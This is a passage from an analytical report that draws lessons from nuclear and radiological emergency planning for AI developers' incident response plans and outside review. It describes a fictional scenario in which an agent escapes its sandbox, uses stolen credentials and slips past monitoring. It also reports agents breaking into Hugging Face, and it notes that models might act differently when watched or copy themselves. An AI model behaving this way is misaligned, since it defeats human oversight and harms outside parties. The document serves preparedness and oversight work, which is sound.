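The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts nuclear plant emergencies into four classes. The definitions in the table come from the NRC's *Emergency Classification*, and the example readings come from NEI 99-01, a scheme that the industry wrote and most American plants use. Doses are in rem, a unit weighted for biological harm. The average American gets about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.

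| Class | Situation | Example reading | What it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety at the plant may be slipping | Radioactive material leaves the plant at twice the permitted rate for an hour | Operators get ready in case things get worse |
| Alert | Safety has slipped substantially, or could | A projected dose of 0.01 rem at the site boundary | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities get regular reports |
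| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed, or probably will | 0.1 rem | Monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff take up their posts |
| General emergency | Serious core damage, with a possible uncontrolled release | 1 rem | Protective actions for the public that officials chose in advance |

Each dose is ten times the one before, and the highest is the level at which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises officials to consider evacuating or sheltering people.

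By the time a dose is measurable at the fence, however, the release has already begun. The NRC's *Appendix E to Part 50*, the main federal rule on what a plant's emergency plan must contain, also requires triggers based on instruments inside the plant, such as the pressure in the containment building. NEI 99-01 combines many of these readings by counting barriers. Three barriers separate the fuel from the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the sealed cooling system and the containment building. If either of the first two fails or comes close to failing, the plant declares an alert. If any two fail or come close to failing, it declares a site area emergency. If two have failed and the third fails or comes close to failing, it declares a general emergency.

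Once instruments show a reading past its trigger, the plant has 15 minutes to declare the emergency and another 15 to notify state and local governments. The warning system should then reach people within about ten miles in roughly 15 minutes. In the most urgent case, the public therefore gets a warning about 45 minutes after the first bad reading. Operators may not treat the first 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the fault and avoid a declaration.

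AI developers could easily adopt the ban on a grace period. An engineer who thinks she can close a gap in a network filter in ten minutes would much rather do that than wake six people. She'll usually be right, but when she's wrong, the company loses the time it most needed.

A plant also agrees on its initial triggers with state and local governments, gets the NRC to approve them, and reviews them with those governments every year. An AI developer that writes its own triggers can quietly loosen them when they become inconvenient, which is harder if a cloud provider or a government agency has a copy.

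The fictional AI developer from the tabletop exercise could use the barrier count too. Suppose its barriers against a misbehaving agent are the sealed environment, the limits on what the agent's credentials can access, and the monitoring. The first inject showed a leak in the environment, which is an alert. At minute 40 the agent had a working password to the company's chat system, so two barriers were gone. At minute 65 the monitoring turned out to be skipping long sessions, which would have put the company in its highest class without anyone having to estimate how dangerous the agent was.

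But a reactor's barriers are physically separate, while one administrator's password might open all of a software company's barriers at once. If such a password leaks, staff should count every barrier it opens as lost.

### The first 100 minutes

A reactor accident usually develops over hours or days, but a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, gives no warning. Musolino and Harper, in *Emergency Response Guidance for the First 48 Hours After the Outdoor Detonation*, argue that officials therefore have to decide during planning how to protect people, rather than immediately after an attack.

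The National Urban Security Technology Laboratory's *Radiological Dispersal Device (RDD) Response Guidance* (2017) turns this idea into a timetable for the first 100 minutes. The laboratory is a federal body that tests equipment for police and fire crews. It concedes that its timetable is optimistic and asks each city to adjust it. Its update, *Radiological Dispersal Device (RDD) Immediate Response Guidance (2nd Edition)* (2025), keeps the same core steps, several of which overlap:

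- Minutes 0 to 5: crews, who carry detectors to every explosion, notice the radiation and confirm it.
- Minutes 5 to 10: the commander reports it, and officials tell everyone within 500 metres to go indoors and ask for outside help.
- Minutes 5 to 40: crews rescue the injured and secure the scene without waiting for anyone to measure the radiation.
- Minutes 15 to 90: teams measure the contamination and map it.
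- After minute 70: evacuation begins, along routes that avoid the worst contamination.

How much evidence responders need depends on what they are about to do. One alarm isn't enough to activate the whole plan, because the detector may be faulty or a harmless source may have set it off. Crews need readings from two instruments, taken at least 15 metres apart, and both should be at least three to five times the normal background. But officials can tell people nearby to go indoors after any explosion, before anyone has confirmed radiation, because walls also protect against smoke and falling debris. The advice is therefore good even if the bomb contained no radioactive material.

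An AI developer could likewise require more evidence for more disruptive actions. A single unusual log entry would be enough to justify copying records and suspending one account, but withdrawing a product would require a second warning sign from a separate system.

A fire crew can't apply "three to five times background" without knowing the background, so the guidance urges cities to map their normal radiation and learn how their own instruments display it. Few people at an AI developer could probably say how many uploads its training machines make on a quiet Saturday night. Finding out takes little effort, and without that number nobody can tell whether 41 uploads in six hours is unusual.

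#### From a reading to an action

Responders use default zones until they have measurements. They keep everyone except rescuers at least 250 metres from the blast and have people within 500 metres stay indoors. Once they know which way the contamination went, they extend the indoor zone to 2,000 metres in that direction. A default zone will be wrong in some places, but responders can set one up immediately and correct it later.

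Rescuers mainly need to divide their dose limit by the dose rate to find how long they can stay. The guidance classifies any area above 10 roentgens an hour as dangerous, and for this kind of radiation a roentgen gives a dose of roughly one rem. At 10 roentgens an hour, a rescuer who should stay below 5 rem can work for about half an hour. Under the EPA's guideline of 25 rem for saving lives, she could work for about two and a half hours. A supervisor can do this calculation in his head when deciding who goes in.

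The IAEA system uses similar reasoning to protect the public. GSR Part 7 starts from a dose that people shouldn't receive, for example 100 millisieverts (10 rem) in the first week. During planning, experts convert this dose into a meter reading, called an operational intervention level. In the IAEA's supporting guidance, the default level for immediate evacuation or substantial shelter is 1,000 microsieverts an hour, measured one metre above the ground. Someone who stood outside at that level for a week would receive 168 millisieverts, and time spent indoors would bring the dose closer to 100. During an emergency, the team can act on the meter reading without estimating a dose.

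#### Messages and outside teams

The first public messages for a radiological emergency are already written and approved, with a blank for the location. They open with two short sentences on the situation and then tell people what to do. An AI developer's version might read: "We have restricted [system] while we investigate unusual activity. If you gave it passwords or access keys, replace them now. We will post an update at [time]." This message is true whether the cause is a thief, a faulty test or the model, so the lawyers can approve it months ahead. If they first see a draft while a journalist is waiting, they will probably remove the advice to replace passwords and keys, which is the useful part.

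The guidance also lists specialists a city can ask for, including National Guard teams that identify hazards, Energy Department teams that measure radiation from aircraft, and doctors who advise on radiation injuries. Most won't arrive within 100 minutes, but some start work remotely at once, for instance by modelling where the plume will go. Cities therefore ask early, often with a request drafted beforehand, and get to know the teams during planning.

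An AI developer has no such list, so it would have to make one. It might include a security firm, its cloud providers, and a few independent researchers who can examine a model's behaviour. Collecting telephone numbers is easy, but confidentiality agreements and access rights can take weeks to arrange, and an expert who can't see the logs can do little on the first night of an incident.

Local crews take early measurements to protect people. Under the guidance, responders also shouldn't withhold these measurements from anyone who needs them for safety, even though they may later become evidence. AI developers could adopt this rule almost unchanged in their response plans, and their lawyers should read it, since a lawyer's first instinct is often to restrict who sees the logs.

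### Whether the person on shift has time

Nuclear plants give the shift manager authority to declare an emergency and start the response. Federal rules let a plant break the conditions of its licence when the public needs immediate protection, if a licensed senior operator approves. The fictional company's new clause 4.2 gives its on-call engineer a small part of that authority.

Even with enough authority, the person in charge of a response can't do the job well if she has too many other duties. The federal planning standards in eCFR's *§ 50.47 Emergency plans* require a nuclear plant to define what on-shift staff do in an emergency and to keep enough of them on duty at all times. Appendix E also requires a detailed analysis showing that these staff have no other responsibilities that would prevent them from doing their emergency tasks on time. A similar analysis of the force duty officer's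 role might have helped Greater Manchester Police.

An AI developer can easily check on paper whether its plan gives one person too much to do. Suppose the plan expects the on-call engineer to do six tasks in the first half hour: suspend credentials (4 minutes), copy logs (10), stop the job (3), page three people (6), set up a new channel (5) and warn affected customers (12). These tasks take 40 minutes in total. The company can find this problem with a spreadsheet before using staff time on a tabletop exercise, and can then bring in a second person or automate the paging.

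### How American nuclear plants rehearse

FEMA's *Supporting Statement A* (2025) describes a required joint exercise involving the nuclear plant, the state and the appropriate local governments. A full exercise normally takes place every two years. At least once every eight years, a state also rehearses protecting food and water within about 50 miles of the plant.

On the day of the exercise, reactor operators work through a scenario they haven't seen, often in a simulator. As they declare each class of emergency, county officials open their emergency centres, choose protective actions and draft warnings. Schools, hospitals, police and bus companies may demonstrate their roles. The organisers don't evacuate the public.

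During an exercise, FEMA's evaluators observe the state and local responders, following the agency's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program Manual* (2023), which FEMA (2025) plans to update in 2027. The NRC's inspectors watch the plant's own staff, then compare the plant's written critique of itself with their notes. A weakness that the plant found and is correcting does it little harm, but one that it overlooked can become a formal finding. This gives the plant a better incentive to be honest than simply grading the exercise would.

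FEMA grades failures by their consequences for the public:

- A Level 1 finding is serious enough that FEMA might conclude that the area can't protect its residents. The responders normally have 120 days to correct it and show that the correction works, often in a repeat exercise.
- A Level 2 finding wouldn't put the public at risk on its own. Responders can sometimes correct it the same day by trying the task again. Otherwise they usually have until the next exercise.
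- A plan issue is a fault in the document and not in what people did.

If serious faults remain, FEMA can withdraw its approval of the off-site plans, but the NRC decides what happens to the plant. Once the NRC finds that preparedness is inadequate, the operator has four months to fix the problems before the NRC considers shutting down the reactor. An agreement between the two agencies, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, lists the NRC's options as notices of violation, fines, orders and shutdown.

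Local governments have had power in this system. Suffolk County, New York, decided in 1983 that the area around the new Shoreham nuclear plant could not be evacuated safely, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. The plant cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial service. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that a plant could get a licence without local cooperation if the company had made a sustained effort to obtain it. The NRC may then presume that local officials would generally follow the company's plan in a real emergency. Even if they did, they would be following an unfamiliar plan for the first time and wouldn't do it well.

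#### How good is the system?

This cycle addresses the failure that did so much harm in Manchester and New Orleans, where an exercise found a fault and nobody fixed it in time. Each finding from a nuclear exercise gets a grade and a deadline, and someone outside the organisation checks the fix. The evidence that the exercises improve real responses is weaker. No American plant has declared a general emergency since the NRC introduced the four emergency classes after Three Mile Island, so plants have used the most important part of the plan only in exercises.

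The exercises also became predictable. For years, most scenarios ended in a large radioactive release, because participants had to demonstrate a response to one. Players learned to expect it and could prepare their next step before the readings showed it was needed. In 2011 the NRC required plants to vary their scenarios over each eight-year exercise cycle. Some must now involve an armed attack, some must escalate quickly, and some must end with little or no release.

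A two-year exercise cycle is too slow for a company that releases several models a year. A developer could instead hold an exercise for each major release and whenever agents get a new kind of access. It could use the grading scale almost unchanged, judging each failure by whether it would have let harm reach people outside the company. No regulator will take away a developer's licence over a bad exercise, but the company could commit to not releasing its next model until it passes a retest on every finding in the most serious grade, and an outsider would need to hold it to that commitment.

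In July, the NRC (2026) proposed letting operators of every type of reactor choose performance-based emergency planning, in which regulators rely more on what a plant can demonstrate than on whether it meets a fixed list of planning standards. Planning zones would also vary with the reactor's design. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), the NRC expects to publish the final rule in February 2027. Performance-based planning probably suits AI developers better than a fixed list, because nobody knows enough to write a good list for them. It also relies more on exercises, so an easy scenario does more harm.

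### Goiânia, 1987

Nuclear plants have hundreds of instruments and trained staff to read them. The accident in Goiânia, Brazil, happened where there were neither.

Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic moved out of its building in the city and left a treatment machine behind without telling the licensing authority. The machine contained a soluble powder form of caesium-137, a strongly radioactive metal. On 13 September 1987, two men looking for scrap took the machine's radioactive source home in a wheelbarrow. Both were soon vomiting, and a doctor attributed one man's symptoms to something he had eaten.

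Within days, one of them punctured the capsule and they sold the pieces to a scrapyard. The powder inside glowed blue in the dark. The scrapyard's owner thought it might be valuable or even supernatural and shared it with family and friends, some of whom rubbed it on their skin. His six-year-old niece handled it while eating.

As people around her fell ill, the owner's wife, Maria Gabriela Ferreira, began to suspect the powder. On 28 September she put what was left of the source in a bag and took it by bus to a public health office, where a doctor left it on a chair in the courtyard. The next day a physicist visiting the city borrowed a radiation detector from a government office that used it to look for uranium. He switched it on some distance from the building, and the needle went to the top of the scale in every direction. He assumed it was broken and fetched another, which did the same.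 He arrived just in time to persuade the fire brigade not to throw the source into a river.

Nobody recognised the accident for 16 days, and finding the main contaminated places took about one more day. The authorities then screened about 112,000 people in a stadium and found that 249 were contaminated. Twenty needed hospital treatment, and four died that October, including Ferreira and the niece.

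The IAEA's review, *The Radiological Accident in Goiânia* (1988), placed the main responsibility for a radioactive source's security on its licence holder. It recommended markings that ordinary people would recognise as a warning, and more caution about soluble sources, since a solid one would have spread far less. It said countries should have clear chains of command and ways to get foreign help quickly. It also warned against the very strict clean-up limits that politicians tend to demand after an accident, because these can add a large economic and social burden for little benefit.

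The abandoned machine resembles an AI developer's old test environment with working credentials and no owner, or a forgotten copy of a model on a contractor's server. Each model copy and agent account needs a named owner, and closing a project should include deleting its copies and accounts or transferring them to a new owner.

The first person to identify the danger in Goiânia had no training and had to guess which office to report it to. A misbehaving AI agent could easily be noticed first by someone in a similar position, such as an administrator at another company who finds strange logins. If she writes to a general support address, her message may wait behind thousands of billing complaints. A developer can test its reporting process by having a stranger report a simulated incident through the public website and timing how long the report takes to reach the security lead.

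People tend to blame the instrument when a reading is far outside what they expect. The physicist handled this well by fetching a second detector straight away, and the first detector had been right. A response plan can require an engineer who sees a seemingly impossible number on a dashboard to check it against another source within minutes instead of filing a ticket about the dashboard.

### Where the comparison fails

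The physicist found the danger within hours of getting his detector. Radiation follows well-understood physics, doesn't react to responders, and shows up on an instrument that costs a few hundred dollars, but an AI incident may have none of these features.

#### There is no unit of danger

A crew can use a radiation meter both to detect unusual radiation and to judge how much harm it will do. A reading of three to five times background indicates contamination, and at 10 roentgens an hour the crew knows to stay no longer than half an hour.

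An AI developer can count uploads, logins or refused commands in its logs, but can rarely tell from them how much harm is likely. Forty-one uploads might be crash reports, while a single upload might contain part of a model's weights. No unit converts these counts into likely harm, as the rem does for radiation. If a developer drew up four classes with tenfold steps between them, the numbers wouldn't be based on any measure of harm, however rigorous they looked. The ladder of doses, the rescuer's time limit and the operational intervention level all depend on such a unit, so developers can't copy them yet.

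The barrier count is the best available substitute because it needs no such unit. GSR Part 7 offers another partial substitute by sorting facilities and activities into five categories according to how bad an emergency there could be. A hospital's X-ray room and a power reactor, for example, need very different plans. Developers already test what their models can do before release, so they could set lower triggers for a model that is good at breaking into computers than for one that isn't. Responders would then know how bad an incident could get, but not how bad it currently is.

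#### Distance means little

Doubling the distance from a small radioactive source cuts the dose rate to a quarter. The laboratory could base its guidance on experiments by the Energy Department's laboratories, and those results still hold because caesium behaves as it did in 1987. But AI models change every few months, so a rule written for one model may not work for the next.

Developers can define the default zone around a suspect agent by access instead of distance. The zone would contain every system that the agent's credentials can open, plus every system that someone could reach from those. A company can list these systems beforehand and practise isolating them. The zone will be too large in some places and will miss any route that nobody knew about, but zones based on distance have similar flaws. Developers can't draw a zone for stolen weights, because the thief can put the copy anywhere.

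Radioactive material also can't multiply, whereas a model can copy itself if it has its weights and somewhere to run, so biosafety is a better guide here. In 2004, researchers at a virology institute in Beijing were infected with the SARS virus at work, apparently from samples that colleagues had failed to inactivate properly. Nine people fell ill and one died. Cleaning the laboratory couldn't end the outbreak, so health workers traced the patients' contacts and quarantined hundreds of people. If a model may have copied itself, responders similarly need to trace each machine it contacted, and then each machine those contacted, before they can declare the incident over, even if the original has stopped.

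#### The hazard may react

Unlike radioactive contamination, which stays in place while a team maps it, a model might behave normally when it is being watched, or might read the responders' plans and act on them. Even a public message can reveal how much the company knows.

Nuclear plants do prepare for one hazard that reacts, a human attacker. Their triggers have to cover armed attack, and Appendix E also requires a way for outside agencies to authenticate messages from the plant. Plants mention this method in the emergency plan but leave out the details. AI developers should copy this practice soon. A thief or an agent could use the chief operating officer's account to tell the on-call engineer to restart a run, and software can now imitate the officer's voice as well. A code word that staff agree on in person and never type is an adequate defence.

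Guards can rehearse against people playing attackers because they have a fair idea of what attackers want and can do. Nobody can be as confident about a new model's goals and capabilities, so a successful rehearsal against last year's model is weak evidence that a developer could handle this year's.

#### What a developer can measure

The organisational lessons mostly apply to AI developers, because a developer can follow them without a detector to measure how dangerous a model is. It can give the person on shift authority and enough time, get its messages approved, sign agreements with outside experts and retest its corrections. The lesson of acting on thresholds before being certain applies only in part, because staff can learn from a crossed threshold that something is wrong, but not how severe their response should be.

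Even with good measurements, responders can do too much. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, more than 50 hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during or soon after hurried evacuations, while nobody died of acute radiation exposure. The NRC will consider a rule to ensure that protective actions in a general emergency are likely to do more good than harm, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm*. Officials can at least attempt that comparison because they can estimate both the dose people would avoid and the risk of moving them.

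An AI developer can work out fairly precisely what it costs to pause a training run or move customers to an older model, but it has to guess how much harm this would prevent. So it will probably gain more from lowering those costs enough to tolerate false alarms than from refining its thresholds for taking these measures.

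## What does outside review add to a response plan?

Outside reviewers are more likely to notice gaps in a response plan, such as the missing deputy in clause 4.2 of the fictional AI developer's plan, because they can't fill them in from memory as the plan's writers tend to.

Outsiders can comment on a draft, observe an exercise, visit as peers who do the same job at a comparable organisation, or investigate after an incident. The table shows how each kind of review applies to the faults from the fictional company's tabletop.

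| Review | What reviewers work from | Fault it would probably have caught | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a draft | The document | The missing deputy and the missing restart rule | Anything that is right on paper and wrong in practice |
| Observation of an exercise | What staff do in an invented incident | The conference number behind the same login as the chat | Whatever the scenario leaves out |
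| Peer review | Documents, interviews and several days of ordinary work | Deleted session records, which an engineer who has revoked credentials elsewhere would ask about | Faults that the whole industry shares |
| Investigation | Records of a real incident | The monitor that skipped long sessions | Parts of the plan that the incident never touched |

Outside reviewers can comment on a draft in only a few days, and at least one AI developer already allows this for another sensitive document. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared an unredacted copy, so METR could also comment on what the public version left out. A response plan needs the same arrangement because a company can't publish its code words or out-of-hours phone numbers, and readers of a shortened version can't judge the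 missing parts.

An outside observer at an exercise learns things that can't be learned from reading the plan, such as whether the security lead backs down when the chief operating officer raises her voice. But the observer sees only one morning and one scenario, and the company usually picks both.

### Peer review in nuclear power

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set its own safety standards and arrange independent evaluations against them. In December 1979, the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this.

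About every two years, an INPO team of roughly 20 people spends around two weeks at a plant. Some are permanent staff, and the others are operators, engineers and managers on loan from other companies. They watch ordinary shifts and simulated accidents, follow maintenance crews, read records and question people at every level. Emergency preparedness is one of the subjects they review. An operator visiting from another plant can tell which shortcuts matter because she has been tempted by the same ones, and she takes the better ideas back to her own plant.

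The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The plant's owner has to respond to the findings, and the next team checks what the company did. INPO doesn't publish the reports or the grades.

INPO relies on peer and financial pressure because it can't fine anyone or close a plant. It has announced grades at a closed meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a poor grade is embarrassing. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that this works because the companies learned from Three Mile Island that one operator's accident could ruin them all. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

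This pressure sometimes fails. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988, INPO's president wrote to the directors of the company that owned the plant, condemning its management, and the company's chairman and president left within months. Rees concludes that private pressure works best when companies know that a regulator can act if that pressure fails.

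Two international programmes work in a similar way. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident, reviews each plant about every four years with a team from other countries' plants. It makes a follow-up visit between reviews and keeps its reports confidential. The IAEA's Emergency Preparedness Review missions examine a whole country's arrangements, and only at the government's invitation. The government first assesses itself against GSR Part 7, then a team of IAEA staff and foreign specialists interviews officials and visits sites for a week or more. The IAEA normally publishes the report unless the government objects, and the government can invite a follow-up mission a few years later.

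WANO made emergency preparedness and severe accidents a standard part of its reviews only after Fukushima. For more than twenty years before that, its experienced reviewers had concentrated on how well plants were run, which was also what their hosts cared about most. An AI developer that invites peers to review it should therefore put the response plan on the agenda. Otherwise, the reviewers will probably spend the visit discussing how to train models.

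#### Did it work?

In 1980, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s, it had fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, equipment improved, and owners lost a lot of money every day a plant was idle. Every operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. Fewer shutdowns also show that plants run more smoothly, but not that they would handle an emergency well.

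Peer reviewers can miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO's reviewers or the NRC's inspectors recognising it.

Critics object that confidential peer review mainly protects the industry. People who live near a nuclear plant can't find out its grade, and reviewers know that their own plants will be reviewed too. In 1984, the campaign group Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC to release incident reports that INPO had given the agency in confidence. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them.

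INPO's defenders reply that plant staff would tell reviewers much less if they expected newspapers to quote them. The NRC also inspects the same plants, publishes its findings and can order a shutdown. This is a good reply for nuclear power, but much of it depends on the NRC. No American agency has comparable powers over AI developers, so developers would need to publish something alongside a confidential review. A reasonable minimum is the date, the subjects covered, the number of serious findings and how many are still open.

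### What investigators could see at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms they worked under.

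OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with METR. Six resembled questions METR had proposed, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR took no fee but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits.

The return visits gave the investigators more complete data. At first, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample couldn't show how many agents found the others' message board and left Hugging Face alone. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board and gave them 1,196 transcripts. To test whether these were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random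 and tried to trace each one to its author. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search its infrastructure directly.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at one million tokens each, or about 50 hours of reading, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents, which ran on a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators' agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied. It also couldn't rule out that the attacking agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, although it thought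 this unlikely.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation, but the investigators could state whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this worry influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but such a worry is predictable when a company can refuse access next time. The US National Transportation Safety Board doesn't have this problem when it investigates a plane crash, because it can compel evidence and keeps the airline and the manufacturer out of its analysis.

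The investigation's most important limit for a response plan was its scope, which left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated the incident and whether its planned fixes were adequate. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company engaged advisers including CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings and help identify changes to its policies and procedures. The outsiders who published their own report were studying the agents, so the closest outside look at procedures came from people advising OpenAI.

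METR had suggested a wider investigation in July. The Decoder reports that one of its questions was whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. METR expected the investigation to take weeks or months.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Under Amodei's pledge, the evaluators would test models, verify that a company followed its own safety practices, and report incidents.

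Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* give details of the Anthropic arrangement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the press coverage of it give the clearest terms for the OpenAI arrangement.

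| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them like colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; for others, OpenAI must be told before any substantive conversation |
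| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The other assignments at OpenAI are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and expects to test the company's monitoring again. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's work will be less extensive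 than METR had proposed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to their colleagues. Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx adds that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

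None of the assignments the two companies have announced mentions a response plan or an exercise. METR's monitoring tests come closest. They can show whether an alarm goes off, but not whether anyone responds to it or has permission to stop the run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists a company's response to worrying behaviour among the things that tests of a finished model miss.

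The METR team at Anthropic could probably look at the response plan without a new agreement, since its remit already includes incidents and practices. But the team can't see legally privileged material, and companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident so that the findings are privileged. If Anthropic did that, METR might not be able to read the most useful after-action reports.

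The limits on talking to staff at OpenAI would be a bigger obstacle to reviewing a plan than to testing a model. For example, an on-call engineer may know that the stop command hasn't worked since March, and she is more likely to mention it over lunch than in an arranged interview. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A stop command is easy to check independently because a reviewer can ask to see it used.

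Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to the companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses the ties itself. Staffing may be the easiest of the three problems to fix, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The lack of authority is the most serious. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It accepts that the parallel is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners.

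### Audit laws and the White House accord

Audits could make some of this access compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, but an audit's value for incident response depends on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the company's own published safety framework, a vague promise is easy to keep. An auditor can confirm that a company "maintains an incident response plan" by finding the document. If the framework promises that the on-call engineer can stop any training run within 15 minutes, and that the company tests this twice a year without warning, the auditor has to look at the paging records. Unfortunately, this closer scrutiny gives companies a reason to promise less.

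California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, already requires large developers to describe in such a framework how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. An auditor can start from that description. The state's auditor registry addresses the separate problem of how a company or the public can tell which auditors are credible, and it doesn't by itself make response plans part of an audit.

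Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as presenting its four assessments as support for that commitment, which the company describes as independent assessment of its "safety controls". A response plan could easily count as a safety control, but up to December 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced an assessment that treated it as one.

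### Who should review the plan?

Nobody has all the qualifications, as the table shows. Its judgements are rough.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Best on daily operations, because they run similar systems | Weak: they may prefer low standards for everyone, or gain from a competitor's trouble | Hardest to grant, because of trade secrets |
| Evaluators such as METR and Apollo | Strong on models, less tested on crisis management | Moderate: companies choose them and can end the access | Already inside two developers |
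| Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Strong on model testing and on threats from other states | Free of commercial ties but open to political pressure | Mostly voluntary |
| Emergency managers | Strong on command, staffing and exercises, weak on models | Strong | Easy to grant, since they need few technical secrets |

Rivals are the only true peers on this list. INPO's experience suggests they would notice things nobody else does, but they are the hardest to bring in. A company could start with someone who left a rival's operations team a year or two ago, or with practitioners from large cloud providers, who deal with failures in similar computing systems. The cloud practitioners would know less about how a model might misbehave, so an evaluator should join them.

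Emergency managers are probably the most neglected candidates for outside reviewer. A plan's most common faults may have little to do with AI. Someone who has run a hospital's emergency department or a county's flood response would quickly ask who is in charge when the head of training can't be reached, but would be much less useful in judging whether revoking credentials is enough to contain a particular agent.

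The best team is therefore mixed, with perhaps five people working for a week. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer, and this suits response plans well. The company might claim that an engineer can stop any run within 15 minutes, that responders have a channel no agent can read, and that staff have fixed every serious fault from the last exercise. The team would spend one day reading the documents, two days interviewing people it chose itself, and one day watching an exercise whose scenario it had written. It would also page the on-call engineer one night without warning.

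The company would receive a full private report, and the public would receive a short one. METR has already done something similar with several developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participants shared their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored those models. METR wrote each participant a private report and published a general one after participants had approved the release of any non-public information. METR designed the exercise to be repeated and could add questions about response plans to the next round.

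Reviewers also need to protect what they learn, since an attacker who obtained a response plan would learn which alarms to avoid and whom to impersonate. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes neither exposed sensitive information. Reviewers should read the plan on the company's premises and leave their notes there.

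A follow-up review matters more than the size of the first review team. The nuclear sector's 120-day deadline for the most serious findings would be a reasonable start, but an AI developer should retest sooner if a major release is due. At least one original reviewer should return for the retest, because a newcomer is more likely to accept a revised document as proof that the fault has been fixed.

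## What have AI developers and governments rehearsed so far?

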